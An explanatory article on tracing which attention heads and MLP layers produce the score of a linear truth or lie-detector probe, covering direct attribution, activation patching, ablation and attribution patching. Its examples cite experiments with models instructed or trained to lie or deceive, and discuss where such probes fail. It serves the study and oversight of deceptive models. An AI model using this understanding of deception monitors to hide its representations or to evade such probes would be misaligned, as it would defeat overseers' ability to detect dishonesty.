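# Tracing which parts of a language model activate a latent-knowledge probe

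## What is a latent-knowledge probe, and what does it mean to ask what activates it?

A latent-knowledge probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a number indicating whether the model represents a statement as true. The number should not depend on what the model outputs. A model can output a falsehood because its training text contained one, because human raters preferred it, or because a user asked for it, and the activations may still carry the correct answer. The name comes from "eliciting latent knowledge", a problem the Alignment Research Center posed in a 2021 report. Most of the interest since then has come from people who want a lie detector for language models. The usual design is still linear. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes, all of them linear.

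When such a probe returns a high number on a prompt, some part of the model's computation produced that number. Asking what activates the probe means asking which part produced the number and how it did so.

### Where the probe reads

Current language models are built on the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of a few thousand numbers, called an embedding. The vector at each token position then passes through a series of layers, 32 of them in a model such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights for that position and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to those weights. An MLP processes each position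 separately, passing its vector through a large set of neurons with a nonlinear step in the middle.

Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. At a given position and layer, the stream is

x = embedding + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLP layers so far.

A linear probe can be traced because x is the sum of the outputs of the model's components, which are the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP layers. The probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, and that weighted sum splits into one term per component.

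Layer normalisation complicates this. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales a copy of it. The original form subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. Llama and many other recent models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large output from one head shrinks every other component's contribution to what the next component reads. A probe on the raw residual stream avoids this rescaling in its own input, but normalisation still affected the inputs of the components that wrote to the stream.

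### Three ways to obtain the probe direction

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, called the probe direction, and usually a constant b. The probe score, w·x, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of w and x. The constant sets the threshold between "true" and "false", and the logistic function σ turns the result into a probability, σ(w·x + b). Training a probe means choosing w and b, and different training methods can produce different values of w.

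Logistic regression needs labelled statements. The experimenter runs each one through the model, records x at a fixed layer and position (often the last token before the answer), and adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), generally with a penalty that keeps w short.

Taking the difference of class means needs labels too, but no optimisation. One averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

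w = μ(true) − μ(false).

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this recipe as a baseline, reversing the sign so that high scores indicate deception and applying a threshold to the score. The recipe ignores how activations spread within each class, whereas logistic regression tilts w away from a feature that blurs the boundary between classes. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the direction that best separates true from false may differ from the direction in which an activation must move to flip its truth value. The two coincide when truth is uncorrelated with the other features in the data, which can't be assumed. This matters for tracing because a component that writes strongly along one direction may write weakly along the other.

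Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two activations differ in truth, but they also differ in the trivial respect that one text ends in "Yes". To remove that, CCS subtracts from each "Yes" activation the average over all "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises, on average over all pairs,

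L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A useless probe that returns 0.5 for everything also achieves this, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, penalises it. That probe has a total loss of 0 + 0.25, while one that returns 0.9 and 0.2 has a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04. The confidence loss is not enough by itself either, since a probe could bring it to zero by calling every statement false. After training, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is used as the probability of "Yes". The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one.

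Averaged over five models of the time and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Later work suggests that the confidence term does more than rule out the 0.5 solution. When Schouten and Bloem blocked that solution another way and dropped the term, accuracy on statements about cities in Llama-2-7B fell from 99% to 67%. Their explanation is that the term pulls w towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and that truth is often one of these in contrast pairs. However, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction need not be knowledge. The accuracy of CCS can also vary with the random start. On one inference dataset, it averaged 71% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

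### What makes the knowledge latent

Latent-knowledge probes assume that a model's activations contain information about whether a statement is true, and that this information, the latent knowledge, remains there whatever the model outputs. It is not obvious why a model trained to predict the next word would have such knowledge. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and likewise for false ones, so a model that separates the two predicts the following text better. Their one-layer toy transformer memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later began to separate true from false along a line. Experiments on pretrained models fit the pattern, but this is only one way the separation can arise, and large models may have learned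 it differently.

A model's activations can distinguish true statements from false ones even when the model is told to lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to be a dishonest assistant and to assess statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" incorrectly. The model judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under a neutral prompt, but only 10% under the deceptive prompt. The activations for statements about cities still formed a true cluster and a false cluster, which were almost linearly separable by layer 14 and stayed apart to layer 32, much as they did under the neutral prompt.

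These clusters don't establish that the model still represents the truth when told to lie. A model that obeys the instruction answers "False" to every true statement, so clusters that separate true statements from false ones also separate the model's upcoming answers. Long and colleagues trained their probes on the instructed answer, and in this setting such a probe differs from a truth probe only in its sign. The clusters also overlapped on less tidy, open-domain claims, at least in the two-dimensional projection that separated them clearly for cities.

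*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that handles this problem better. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. For sums, the Bob rule accepted a result whose first digit was one too high. They trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the right answer and the model's answer coincide, so the training data don't determine which of the two a probe will track. They then tested the probes on Bob prompts, where the two can differ. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts,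 so the model still represented the right answer on Bob prompts, and the direction learned from Alice prompts still detected it. This held mainly in the middle layers, and some probes in later layers tracked Bob's answers instead.

### Probe score and probe accuracy

A probe gives a score to a single activation, taken from one prompt at one layer and position. Its accuracy is the share of statements in a dataset that land on the correct side of the threshold. A trace explains individual scores, including those on statements the probe gets wrong, which may be the more interesting ones to trace. The size of a score means little on its own, because doubling w and b doubles every score and leaves accuracy unchanged. One can instead interpret the difference between two scores from the same probe, for instance on two prompts that differ by a word.

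High accuracy does not determine which direction a probe has found. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. He used two probes fitted on ally prompts, one with a particular wording of the instructions and the other with a reference wording. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on held-out ally prompts. On the same rival prompts, however, their AUROCs for the true bit were 0.080 and 0.986 respectively, which means the first probe ranked nearly everything backwards. The two probes therefore have different directions, so tracing what activates one is not the same as tracing what activates the other.

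### Decodable information and used information

Information is decodable if a probe can read it from a model's activations, and the model uses that information if its later computation depends on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives two reasons to interpret probe results carefully. First, a probe can do well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give word types random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as easily. Second, a probe that passes this check does not show that the model relies on the decoded information. Elazar and colleagues tested reliance in 2021 by deleting the information a probe had found and observing the model's behaviour. They found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task,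 as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts.

A probe can read information that a model doesn't need for its task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of many types, a task that requires finding the bracket opened last. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, yet removing the depth directions did not hurt the models' performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link. However, further interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the head attends. The deletion therefore showed only that these models, with two layers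 and one head per layer, could manage without the depth directions in the residual stream.

### What a trace can answer

Starting from a probe score, a trace can take up three questions:

- Which components wrote the signal into the activation that the probe reads?
- Which earlier computation produced what those components wrote?
- Does the model's output depend on the signal?

These questions can have quite different answers. Suppose a probe reads at the full stop after "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." An attention head in layer 12 might write most of the score while only carrying over a result that an MLP layer computed several layers earlier at the word "Japan". The head is then the answer to what writes the score, and the MLP layer is part of the answer to where it originates. Neither finding shows whether later layers use the signal when the model chooses between "True" and "False".

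We can't answer any of the three questions from probe accuracy, because we compute it from only the activations at a single layer and a list of labels. The accuracy would not change if the earlier layers produced the same activations in a different way, or if someone replaced every later layer.

In Jayabahu's game, a probe fitted on ally and rival prompts together could read a bit stated in the prompt from Google's Gemma-2-9B, with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 4 onwards. In another version, the prompt gave two quantities and a rule for comparing them, and the model had to work out the bit. There the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then climbed to 1.000. The two results are identical in the deep layers, but the stated bit may be only a retained copy of a prompt token, while the late arrival of the inferred bit is evidence against copying. The perfect readout of the stated bit also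 did not mean that the probe direction controlled the answer. In a Gemma model trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, adding the direction to the residual stream made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. A similarly trained Qwen2.5-14B did respond when a larger amount was added, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the bit, because an addition of the same size and sign on every trial may simply favour one answer over the other.

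## How is a probe's score divided among attention heads and MLP layers?

Because the activation x is the sum of the outputs of the model's components, x = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, the probe score is a sum as well:

w·x = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ.

Each term w·c is the direct attribution of the score to one component, and is positive if the component raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The terms plus the probe's constant b, which is not attributed to any component, add up exactly to the score. A probe that reads Llama-3.1-8B after layer 16 has 529 terms: one for the embedding, 512 for the heads (32 per layer) and 16 for the MLP layers.

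Direct attribution shows which components wrote the signal into x, but not where it originated. It also leaves out the effects of later heads, which can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that, in the version of the method that targets output tokens, cancellation can give the direct term the opposite sign to the head's true effect.

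### From output tokens to probes

Direct logit attribution, the version of this method for output tokens, came first. To predict the next token, a transformer multiplies its final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the token's unembedding vector to find how much that component raised or lowered the logit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) credits the idea to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in 2020. Replacing the unembedding vector with w gives the attribution of a probe score.

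Researchers still use the original method to study what individual heads do. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that fills in Sudoku grids. One middle-layer head collects information about a group of columns, and its output lowers the logits of digits already in those columns and raises the logits of the missing digits.

The terms add up for scores and logits but not for probabilities. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements in generated text, aims to divide a token's probability among heads. The heads' outputs sum exactly to the attention output, but the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities is nonlinear, so the method divides logits instead. A probe's logistic function σ is also nonlinear, so *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) removes it from a probe for refusals before passing each head's output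 through the probe separately.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model's residual stream has only two entries and a probe has w = (0.6, 0.8). The model processes a true statement and a false one that differs by one word. The probe reads the residual stream at the full stop, which has the same embedding in both statements.

| Component | Output (true) | w·c (true) | Output (false) | w·c (false) | Difference |
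|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Head A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| MLP | (0, 1) | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | (2, 4) | 4.4 | (2, 0.5) | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Head A contributes the most to the true statement's score, but it contributes the same amount to the false statement's score, so it accounts for none of the 2.8 difference between them. Head B accounts for 2.4 of that difference, or 86%, although it contributes only half as much as head A to the true statement's score.

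Suppose that b = −3, so that the probe classifies a statement as true if its score exceeds 3. It then classifies both statements correctly. Subtracting head A's output from x would lower the true statement's score to 2.4, and the probe would classify it as false. In that sense, head A is necessary for the correct classification. But its output acts like a constant for these two statements, adding 2.0 to both scores, so changing b from −3 to −1 after the subtraction would make both classifications correct again.

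So which component activates the probe depends on what we compare its output with. It is head A if we compare with an output of zero, and head B if we compare with the false twin. We can also compare each component's output with its average over a dataset, which removes whatever the component writes on every input.

### Comparisons in real models

Trained models do contain components that behave like head A. Chen and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an old and much-analysed model, completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". They started from direct logit attribution and passed the credit for the predicted name back through earlier components. First-layer components received a lot of credit on every prompt. On matched prompts without the task, their credit stayed the same, while credit fell sharply for the components that earlier experiments had shown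 to matter. Without the matched prompts, the first layer would have looked important to the task.

One can attribute the difference in score between two prompts directly to components, using the change in each component's output. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) do this with prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Their target direction is the difference between the model's final-layer activations when it processes each answer, "Paris" or "Rome", alone. The components' terms again add up to the total change along that direction.

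A whole dataset calls for an average. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scores heads by the average difference between two classes of prompt, projected onto a chosen direction. Applied to a truth probe, the formula is

score(h) = average over pairs of w·[c_h(true) − c_h(false)].

If w is itself the difference of class means on the same data, these averages, taken over all components, sum to w·w.

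However, averaging can hide a component that matters. If a head adds 3 to the score difference on half the pairs and subtracts 3 on the other half, its average contribution is zero, but it may determine the probe's verdict on many pairs.

The missing comparison and the averaging both affect how much one can conclude from *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025). They trained a probe to detect whether the last sentence of a text is unsupported by the preceding text, then attributed its score by multiplying each component's output c by the gradient of the score with respect to the residual stream. For an output written directly into the probed activation, the gradient is the probe's weight vector w, so the result is w·c. For earlier outputs, the gradient also includes effects that pass through later components, so the result includes more than direct attribution.

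With a probe at layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 pushed towards "unsupported", the MLP in layer 9 pushed strongly against it, and the other MLPs contributed almost nothing. This pattern held on all three datasets, whereas the attributions to heads fluctuated around zero and different heads ranked highest on each dataset. These attributions are averages over the 100 highest-scoring texts in each dataset, so an MLP that contributed the same amount on supported sentences would have just as large an average, like head A in the toy example. The heads' averages could be near zero because large contributions of opposite sign on different texts cancel out.

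### Splitting a head's term by source token

An attention head's output is also a sum, with one part for each source token, meaning the current token or an earlier one. Let αⱼ be the head's attention weight for token j, vⱼ the value vector it computes from the residual stream there, and W_O the output matrix that turns the weighted sum of value vectors into the head's output. The head's term in the probe score is therefore

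w·c = α₁(w·W_O v₁) + α₂(w·W_O v₂) + … + α_t(w·W_O v_t),

where t is the position the probe reads.

Suppose the true statement in the example was "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." and that head B gave the following attention weights to three of its tokens and zero to the rest:

| Source token | Attention weight α | W_O v | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0.1 | (0, 4) | 0.32 |
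| Japan | 0.4 | (−2.5, 4) | 0.68 |

The contributions sum to head B's term of 1.0. Half of the attention goes to "The", which contributes nothing, so the attention weights alone would be misleading about where the signal came from. Heads in real models often give the first token a large weight regardless of the text.

This split takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain why head B attended to "Japan", which depends on other computations in the head. A contribution from the position of "Japan" also does not have to come from the word itself. By the middle layers, earlier heads have copied information from "Tokyo" and the other preceding words into that position, and the MLPs there may have combined it.

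Unlike attention heads, MLP layers don't have source tokens, because they process each position separately. An MLP's term can instead be divided among its neurons, because the layer's output is the sum of the neurons' fixed output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Dividing the term among the heads that supplied the MLP's input is harder, because the neurons respond nonlinearly to the sum of those inputs.

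### HeadScore and TokenScore

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) applies this kind of splitting to trained probes. The probes classify the relation between two entities, such as "child", "spouse" or "crosses" (as a bridge crosses a river), rather than whether a statement is true. The model receives a sentence with the two names blanked out and has to fill them in, and the probe reads the model's activations just before the model produces the second name. The researchers tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

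A probe on the residual stream applies the same w to every component. Popovič and Färber instead gave the probe each head's contribution before the model adds them together, with separate weights for each head. From all these numbers they kept the 3,000 per relation that best picked it out in the training examples. The probe calculates a logit for every relation from its inputs x_m and weights W_c,m, and chooses the relation ĉ with the highest logit. To explain that choice, they compare the weights for ĉ with a mixture of the weights for all other relations:

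ΔW = W_ĉ − Σ π_c W_c, summed over the relations c other than ĉ.

The mixing proportions π_c come from a softmax over the other relations' logits, so the closest rivals count most. A head's score adds up the inputs that came from it,

HeadScore(h) = Σ ΔW_m x_m, over the inputs m from head h,

and a token's score adds up the parts of the inputs that the heads took from that token,

TokenScore(j) = Σ ΔW_m x_m(j), over all inputs m.

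With two classes, "true" and "false", the mixture contains one competing class, so ΔW is the difference between two weight vectors. HeadScore then has the same form as w·c, except that w varies from head to head.

With five relations and five training examples of each, probes on the separate head contributions were about 90 to 91% accurate across the four models, compared with 75 to 87% for probes on the whole attention output. The gap may arise because summing the heads' outputs can cancel information that separate weights preserve. With only one example per relation, the separate contributions did worse, at 38 to 43% against 59 to 66% for the whole output. Restricting the inputs to what the heads took from the last token of the first name lowered five-example accuracy to about 65%, so much of the useful signal came from elsewhere in the prompt.

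Popovič and Färber then made the task harder by using 16 relations, and accuracy varied widely among them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". They ranked the heads by the absolute size of HeadScore and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the total. Relations that needed fewer heads tended to have higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the probe's predictions of that relation were correct. They suggest that this concentration in fewer heads could indicate how good a probe is when labelled test data are scarce. However, the evidence is a correlation over 16 relations, and the relations that needed fewer heads may simply be easier. "Constellation" has only 88 possible answers in Wikidata, while "part of" has more than half a million. It is an open question whether concentration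 also indicates how good a truth probe is.

TokenScore can help check whether a probe relies on telltale words. In one correct classification of "crosses", it was high for "crosses the river" but also for "Bridge", a word that often accompanies the relation without expressing it. To see how common this was, the researchers measured how characteristic each word was of a relation in the training examples and compared those measurements with the words' TokenScores. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (about 0.1). Between 5 and 8% of the probe's errors met a strict criterion for reliance on such words. Still, nearly half of the positive TokenScore fell on words typical of the predicted relation, so the probe clearly uses word cues to some extent.

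Popovič and Färber warn that their scores explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation. The probe's weights come from its own training, and the language model may have no component that combines the heads' outputs in the same way. A high HeadScore means that the probe relied on what the head wrote, but later layers may not use it.

### A separate probe for each head

An older way to look for "truthful" heads is to train a new probe on each one. Li, Patel and colleagues did this with Meta's LLaMA-7B in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They took the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which were written to elicit common misconceptions, and matched them with true and false answers, giving 5,918 pairs. For each head, they recorded the activation at the last token and trained a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones. The classifiers for many heads did no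 better than chance (50%), but the best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs.

They then shifted the activations of the most accurate heads in the "true" direction while the model generated text. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers on the same benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. They used the per-head probes to choose where to intervene and did not explain the score of any probe on the residual stream.

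The two methods look at a head along different directions. The probes of Li and colleagues read a head's internal vector z, before the output matrix turns it into the contribution c = W_O z. Direct attribution can be written in terms of the same vector:

w·c = w·(W_O z) = (W_Oᵀw)·z.

The direction W_Oᵀw is fixed once we have chosen the probe on the residual stream. A per-head probe is trained separately to find the direction in z that best separates true from false, which may be unrelated to W_Oᵀw.

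A head may therefore carry decodable truth information and write none of it along w. If the example had a third head, C, with output (4, −3) on the true statement and (−4, 3) on the false one, a probe trained on head C would separate the two easily. Yet head C's term in the original score would be 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 for the true statement, and also 0 for the false one. Retraining w on sums that include head C would probably make use of its output, so the zero depends on the chosen probe direction. In a real model, another component may cancel what such a head writes, or the head may sit above the layer that the residual-stream probe reads, in which case it cannot contribute to the score. A head can also have a large term without carrying truth information. Head A has the largest term in the true statement's score, but its output is identical on both statements, so a probe trained on it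 would be at chance.

Researchers still rank heads with separate probes. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) probes the heads of Vicuna-7B and applies the ranking to LLaVA-1.5, which is built on Vicuna-7B and also processes images. The three top-ranked heads attended to parts of the image relevant to the question, whereas attention in the bottom three depended mostly on position. This is some evidence that the ranking reflects a real difference between heads, but the ranking doesn't measure how much any head adds to a probe's score.

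Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, found that ranking heads by probe accuracy can also be a poor way to choose which ones to steer. They used directions that separated mathematics problems a model answered correctly from those it got wrong. Most heads carried information about this distinction. When the researchers steered the heads with the most accurate probes, as Li and colleagues had done, the models' accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

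They then used a score close to direct attribution. They passed each head's correctness direction through the output matrix and measured how far the result pointed towards the tokens that tend to begin correct answers. Steering the eight heads with the highest scores, within a few late layers, raised accuracy in all nine combinations. The target here was the model's first output token, not a probe score. Part of the gain came from a change in how the models answered. Correct answers often began with "To", and the steered models tended to open with that word and work through the problem before giving a result.

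## How do interventions test which components cause the score?

Researchers can test whether a component causes a probe's score by changing the component's output during a run, letting the change affect the rest of the model, and measuring the new score. Direct attribution can't show how the rest of the model would change, because it uses only the outputs from an ordinary run.

The most common intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from another run. With a probe score s as the measured quantity, it works like this:

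1. Run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." Save every component's output and note the score, s(true).
2. Run it on a false twin with the same number of tokens, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Peru." Note s(false).
3. Run the false twin again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved output from the true statement. The model computes everything after that point as usual. Note s(patched).
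4. Repeat step 3 for each component of interest.

The result for a component is the share of the score difference that it restores:

share restored = [s(patched) − s(false)] / [s(true) − s(false)].

A share of 0 means the swap did not change the score, and a share of 1 means it restored the whole difference. Values outside this range are possible. The probe's constant b and the arbitrary length of w cancel out.

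The method comes from causal mediation analysis. Judea Pearl defined the underlying quantity in 2001, and Vig and colleagues applied it to the neurons and attention heads of language models in 2020, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024). Most studies measure the difference between two output logits, and *A Implies B* (2024) rescales that difference to roughly 0 to 1, much like the share above. A probe score can replace the logit difference, and the model's run can then stop at the probe's layer.

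In the previous section's worked example, suppose that the MLP comes after both heads. Its input at the full stop is the sum of the embedding and the two heads' outputs, and only head B's output differs between the statements. The change in the MLP's output must therefore come from head B. Patching gives:

| Patched component | Score of the false twin after patching | Share restored | Share by direct attribution |
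|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Head B | 4.4 | 100% | 86% |
| MLP | 2.0 | 14% | 14% |

The restored shares add up to 114% because they count the MLP's 0.4 twice, once for the MLP, which wrote it, and once for head B, which caused it.

Some components contribute only indirectly. An early head might copy "Tokyo" to the position of "Japan", where an MLP detects that the two words match, and a later head might move the result to the full stop. Direct attribution gives the copying head exactly zero because that head writes to a position the probe doesn't read. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note the same limitation in *AtP* for output tokens, on which nothing at an earlier position has a direct effect.

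However, patching finds the copying head only with a twin that names a different city, such as "The city of Lima is in Japan." The head copies "Tokyo" in both statements above, so swapping its output between them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces the difference between two prompts, so it misses components unaffected by that difference, however much the model depends on them.

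### Restoring a signal and removing one

The steps above restore a signal to the false twin. The reverse test removes the signal by running the true statement with outputs inserted from the false twin. If a component affects the score only by adding its output directly to the probed activation, both tests change the score by the same amount, w·[c(true) − c(false)], in opposite directions. The amounts can differ when components interact.

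Suppose the true statement is "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and its twin is "The city of Lima is in Norway". Suppose also that one head supplies the city to an MLP, another supplies the country, and the MLP responds only if the two match. Restoring only the city in the twin gives the MLP "Tokyo" and "Norway", and restoring only the country gives it "Lima" and "Japan". Neither pair matches, so restoring either head's signal alone has no effect. Removing either head's signal from the true statement breaks the match, so removal identifies both heads.

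The opposite happens when two heads deliver the same signal and the MLP needs only one copy. Removing one head changes nothing, but restoring either one brings back the full response. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to AND and OR gates. They say that restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient, and removing it tests whether it is necessary.

A component can restore the whole score even if it computed little of the result, because its saved output already reflects what earlier components did on the true statement. For example, a late head that only copies their result to the full stop can have a share of 1.

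The same choice arises for reward models, which are language models trained to give a response a single score. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), built for studying these models, uses a preferred and a rejected response as the two prompts and removes signals by default. Researchers can also patch many components together. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), patching five attention layers made a model that had been told to lie answer correctly much more often.

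### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output without needing a twin statement. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. In the worked example, zero-ablating head A removes its direct contribution of 2.0 from the score, and the resulting change in the MLP's output may change the score further. If head A writes the same vector on every statement, mean-ablating it changes nothing.

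Mean-ablation and zero-ablation can give very different results. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found a neuron in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, that was more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes. Mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while zero-ablating it raised the loss to 0.559. Much of the increase from zero-ablation may have come from removing the neuron's usual level of activity rather than its information about baseball.

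A component may also never output zero in normal use, so setting its output to zero can give later components inputs unlike any in training. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a component's outputs form one cluster for true statements and another for false ones, their average lies between the clusters, where the output for a real statement may never fall. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching from a twin for this reason, and because it keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. With any of these methods, later layers may partly compensate for the change. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also shows that different ways of corrupting the prompt and different metrics can lead to different interpretations of the same model.

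### Patching a single connection

Patching a component's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. Path patching changes that output for only one chosen receiver. In the worked example, patching only the connection from head B to the MLP raises the false twin's score by 0.4, and patching only the connection from head B to the probe raises it by 2.4. These add up to head B's full effect of 2.8. Direct attribution of a score difference is the special case of path patching in which the probe is the receiver.

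Path patching can separate two cases that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. A head may affect the score only through an MLP that takes its output as input, or it may produce the signal itself, which the MLP then amplifies. Removing the head lowers the score in both cases, but the direct path from the head to the probe affects the score only in the second.

The number of connections grows quickly. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B from the previous section has 529 components below it, with more than 130,000 connections among them, even before counting token positions separately.

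### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one run of the model for every component or connection. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient. If a is a component's output in the current run and a′ is its output in the other run, then

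estimated change in score = (a′ − a)·∂s/∂a,

with the gradient taken at a. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimates for all components. The estimate is exact for a component that writes only straight into the probed activation.

O'Neill and colleagues calculated attributions for their probe of unsupported statements by multiplying each component's output by the gradient. This is the attribution patching estimate with zero as the replacement and the sign reversed, so it approximates the result of zero-ablating each component. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also applies attribution patching to targets inside the model. Its targets are sparse features, which are learned directions that are active only a few at a time, and it ranks the attention heads that drive them. For a feature related to "on top of", a highly ranked head attended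 to the relevant parts of the image, while the lowest-ranked heads did not.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from a to a′. This can fail for a neuron with a ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the neuron's output adds to the probe score with a weight of 1. When the swap removes the signal by changing the input from 2 to −1, the output falls from 2 to 0, so the true change in the score is −2. The slope at 2 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (−3) = −3, which overstates the neuron's importance. When the swap restores the signal by changing the input from −1 to 2, the true change is +2, but the slope at −1 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the neuron looks irrelevant.

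Taking several smaller steps improves the estimate. If we divide the path into three equal steps and use the slope in the middle of each, the estimates are −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 in one direction and 0 + 1 + 1 = +2 in the other, both correct. Integrated gradients uses this idea by averaging the gradient along the path, which requires more backward passes.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components, and their method, AtP*, corrects both. One is saturation in attention. When a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, small changes barely affect the attention weights, just as they don't affect the output of the ReLU at −1. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them.

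The gradient estimate can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values. The two effects then don't cancel in every estimate.

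Kramár and colleagues still advise patching the highest-ranked components exactly. This reveals components that the estimate overrated, but not those it missed. To estimate how large the missed effects could be, they patch random groups of the remaining components.

More recent work suggests that factual tasks, which are the closest to what a truth probe reads, are among the hardest for attribution patching. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured its error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 20% when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name and 53% when it had to complete a fact. They traced most of the error to how later layers respond, rather than to nonlinearity at the patched component. Adding a term for the curvature of that response and applying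 the correction in five steps cut the error to 3.5% on names but only to 49% on facts.

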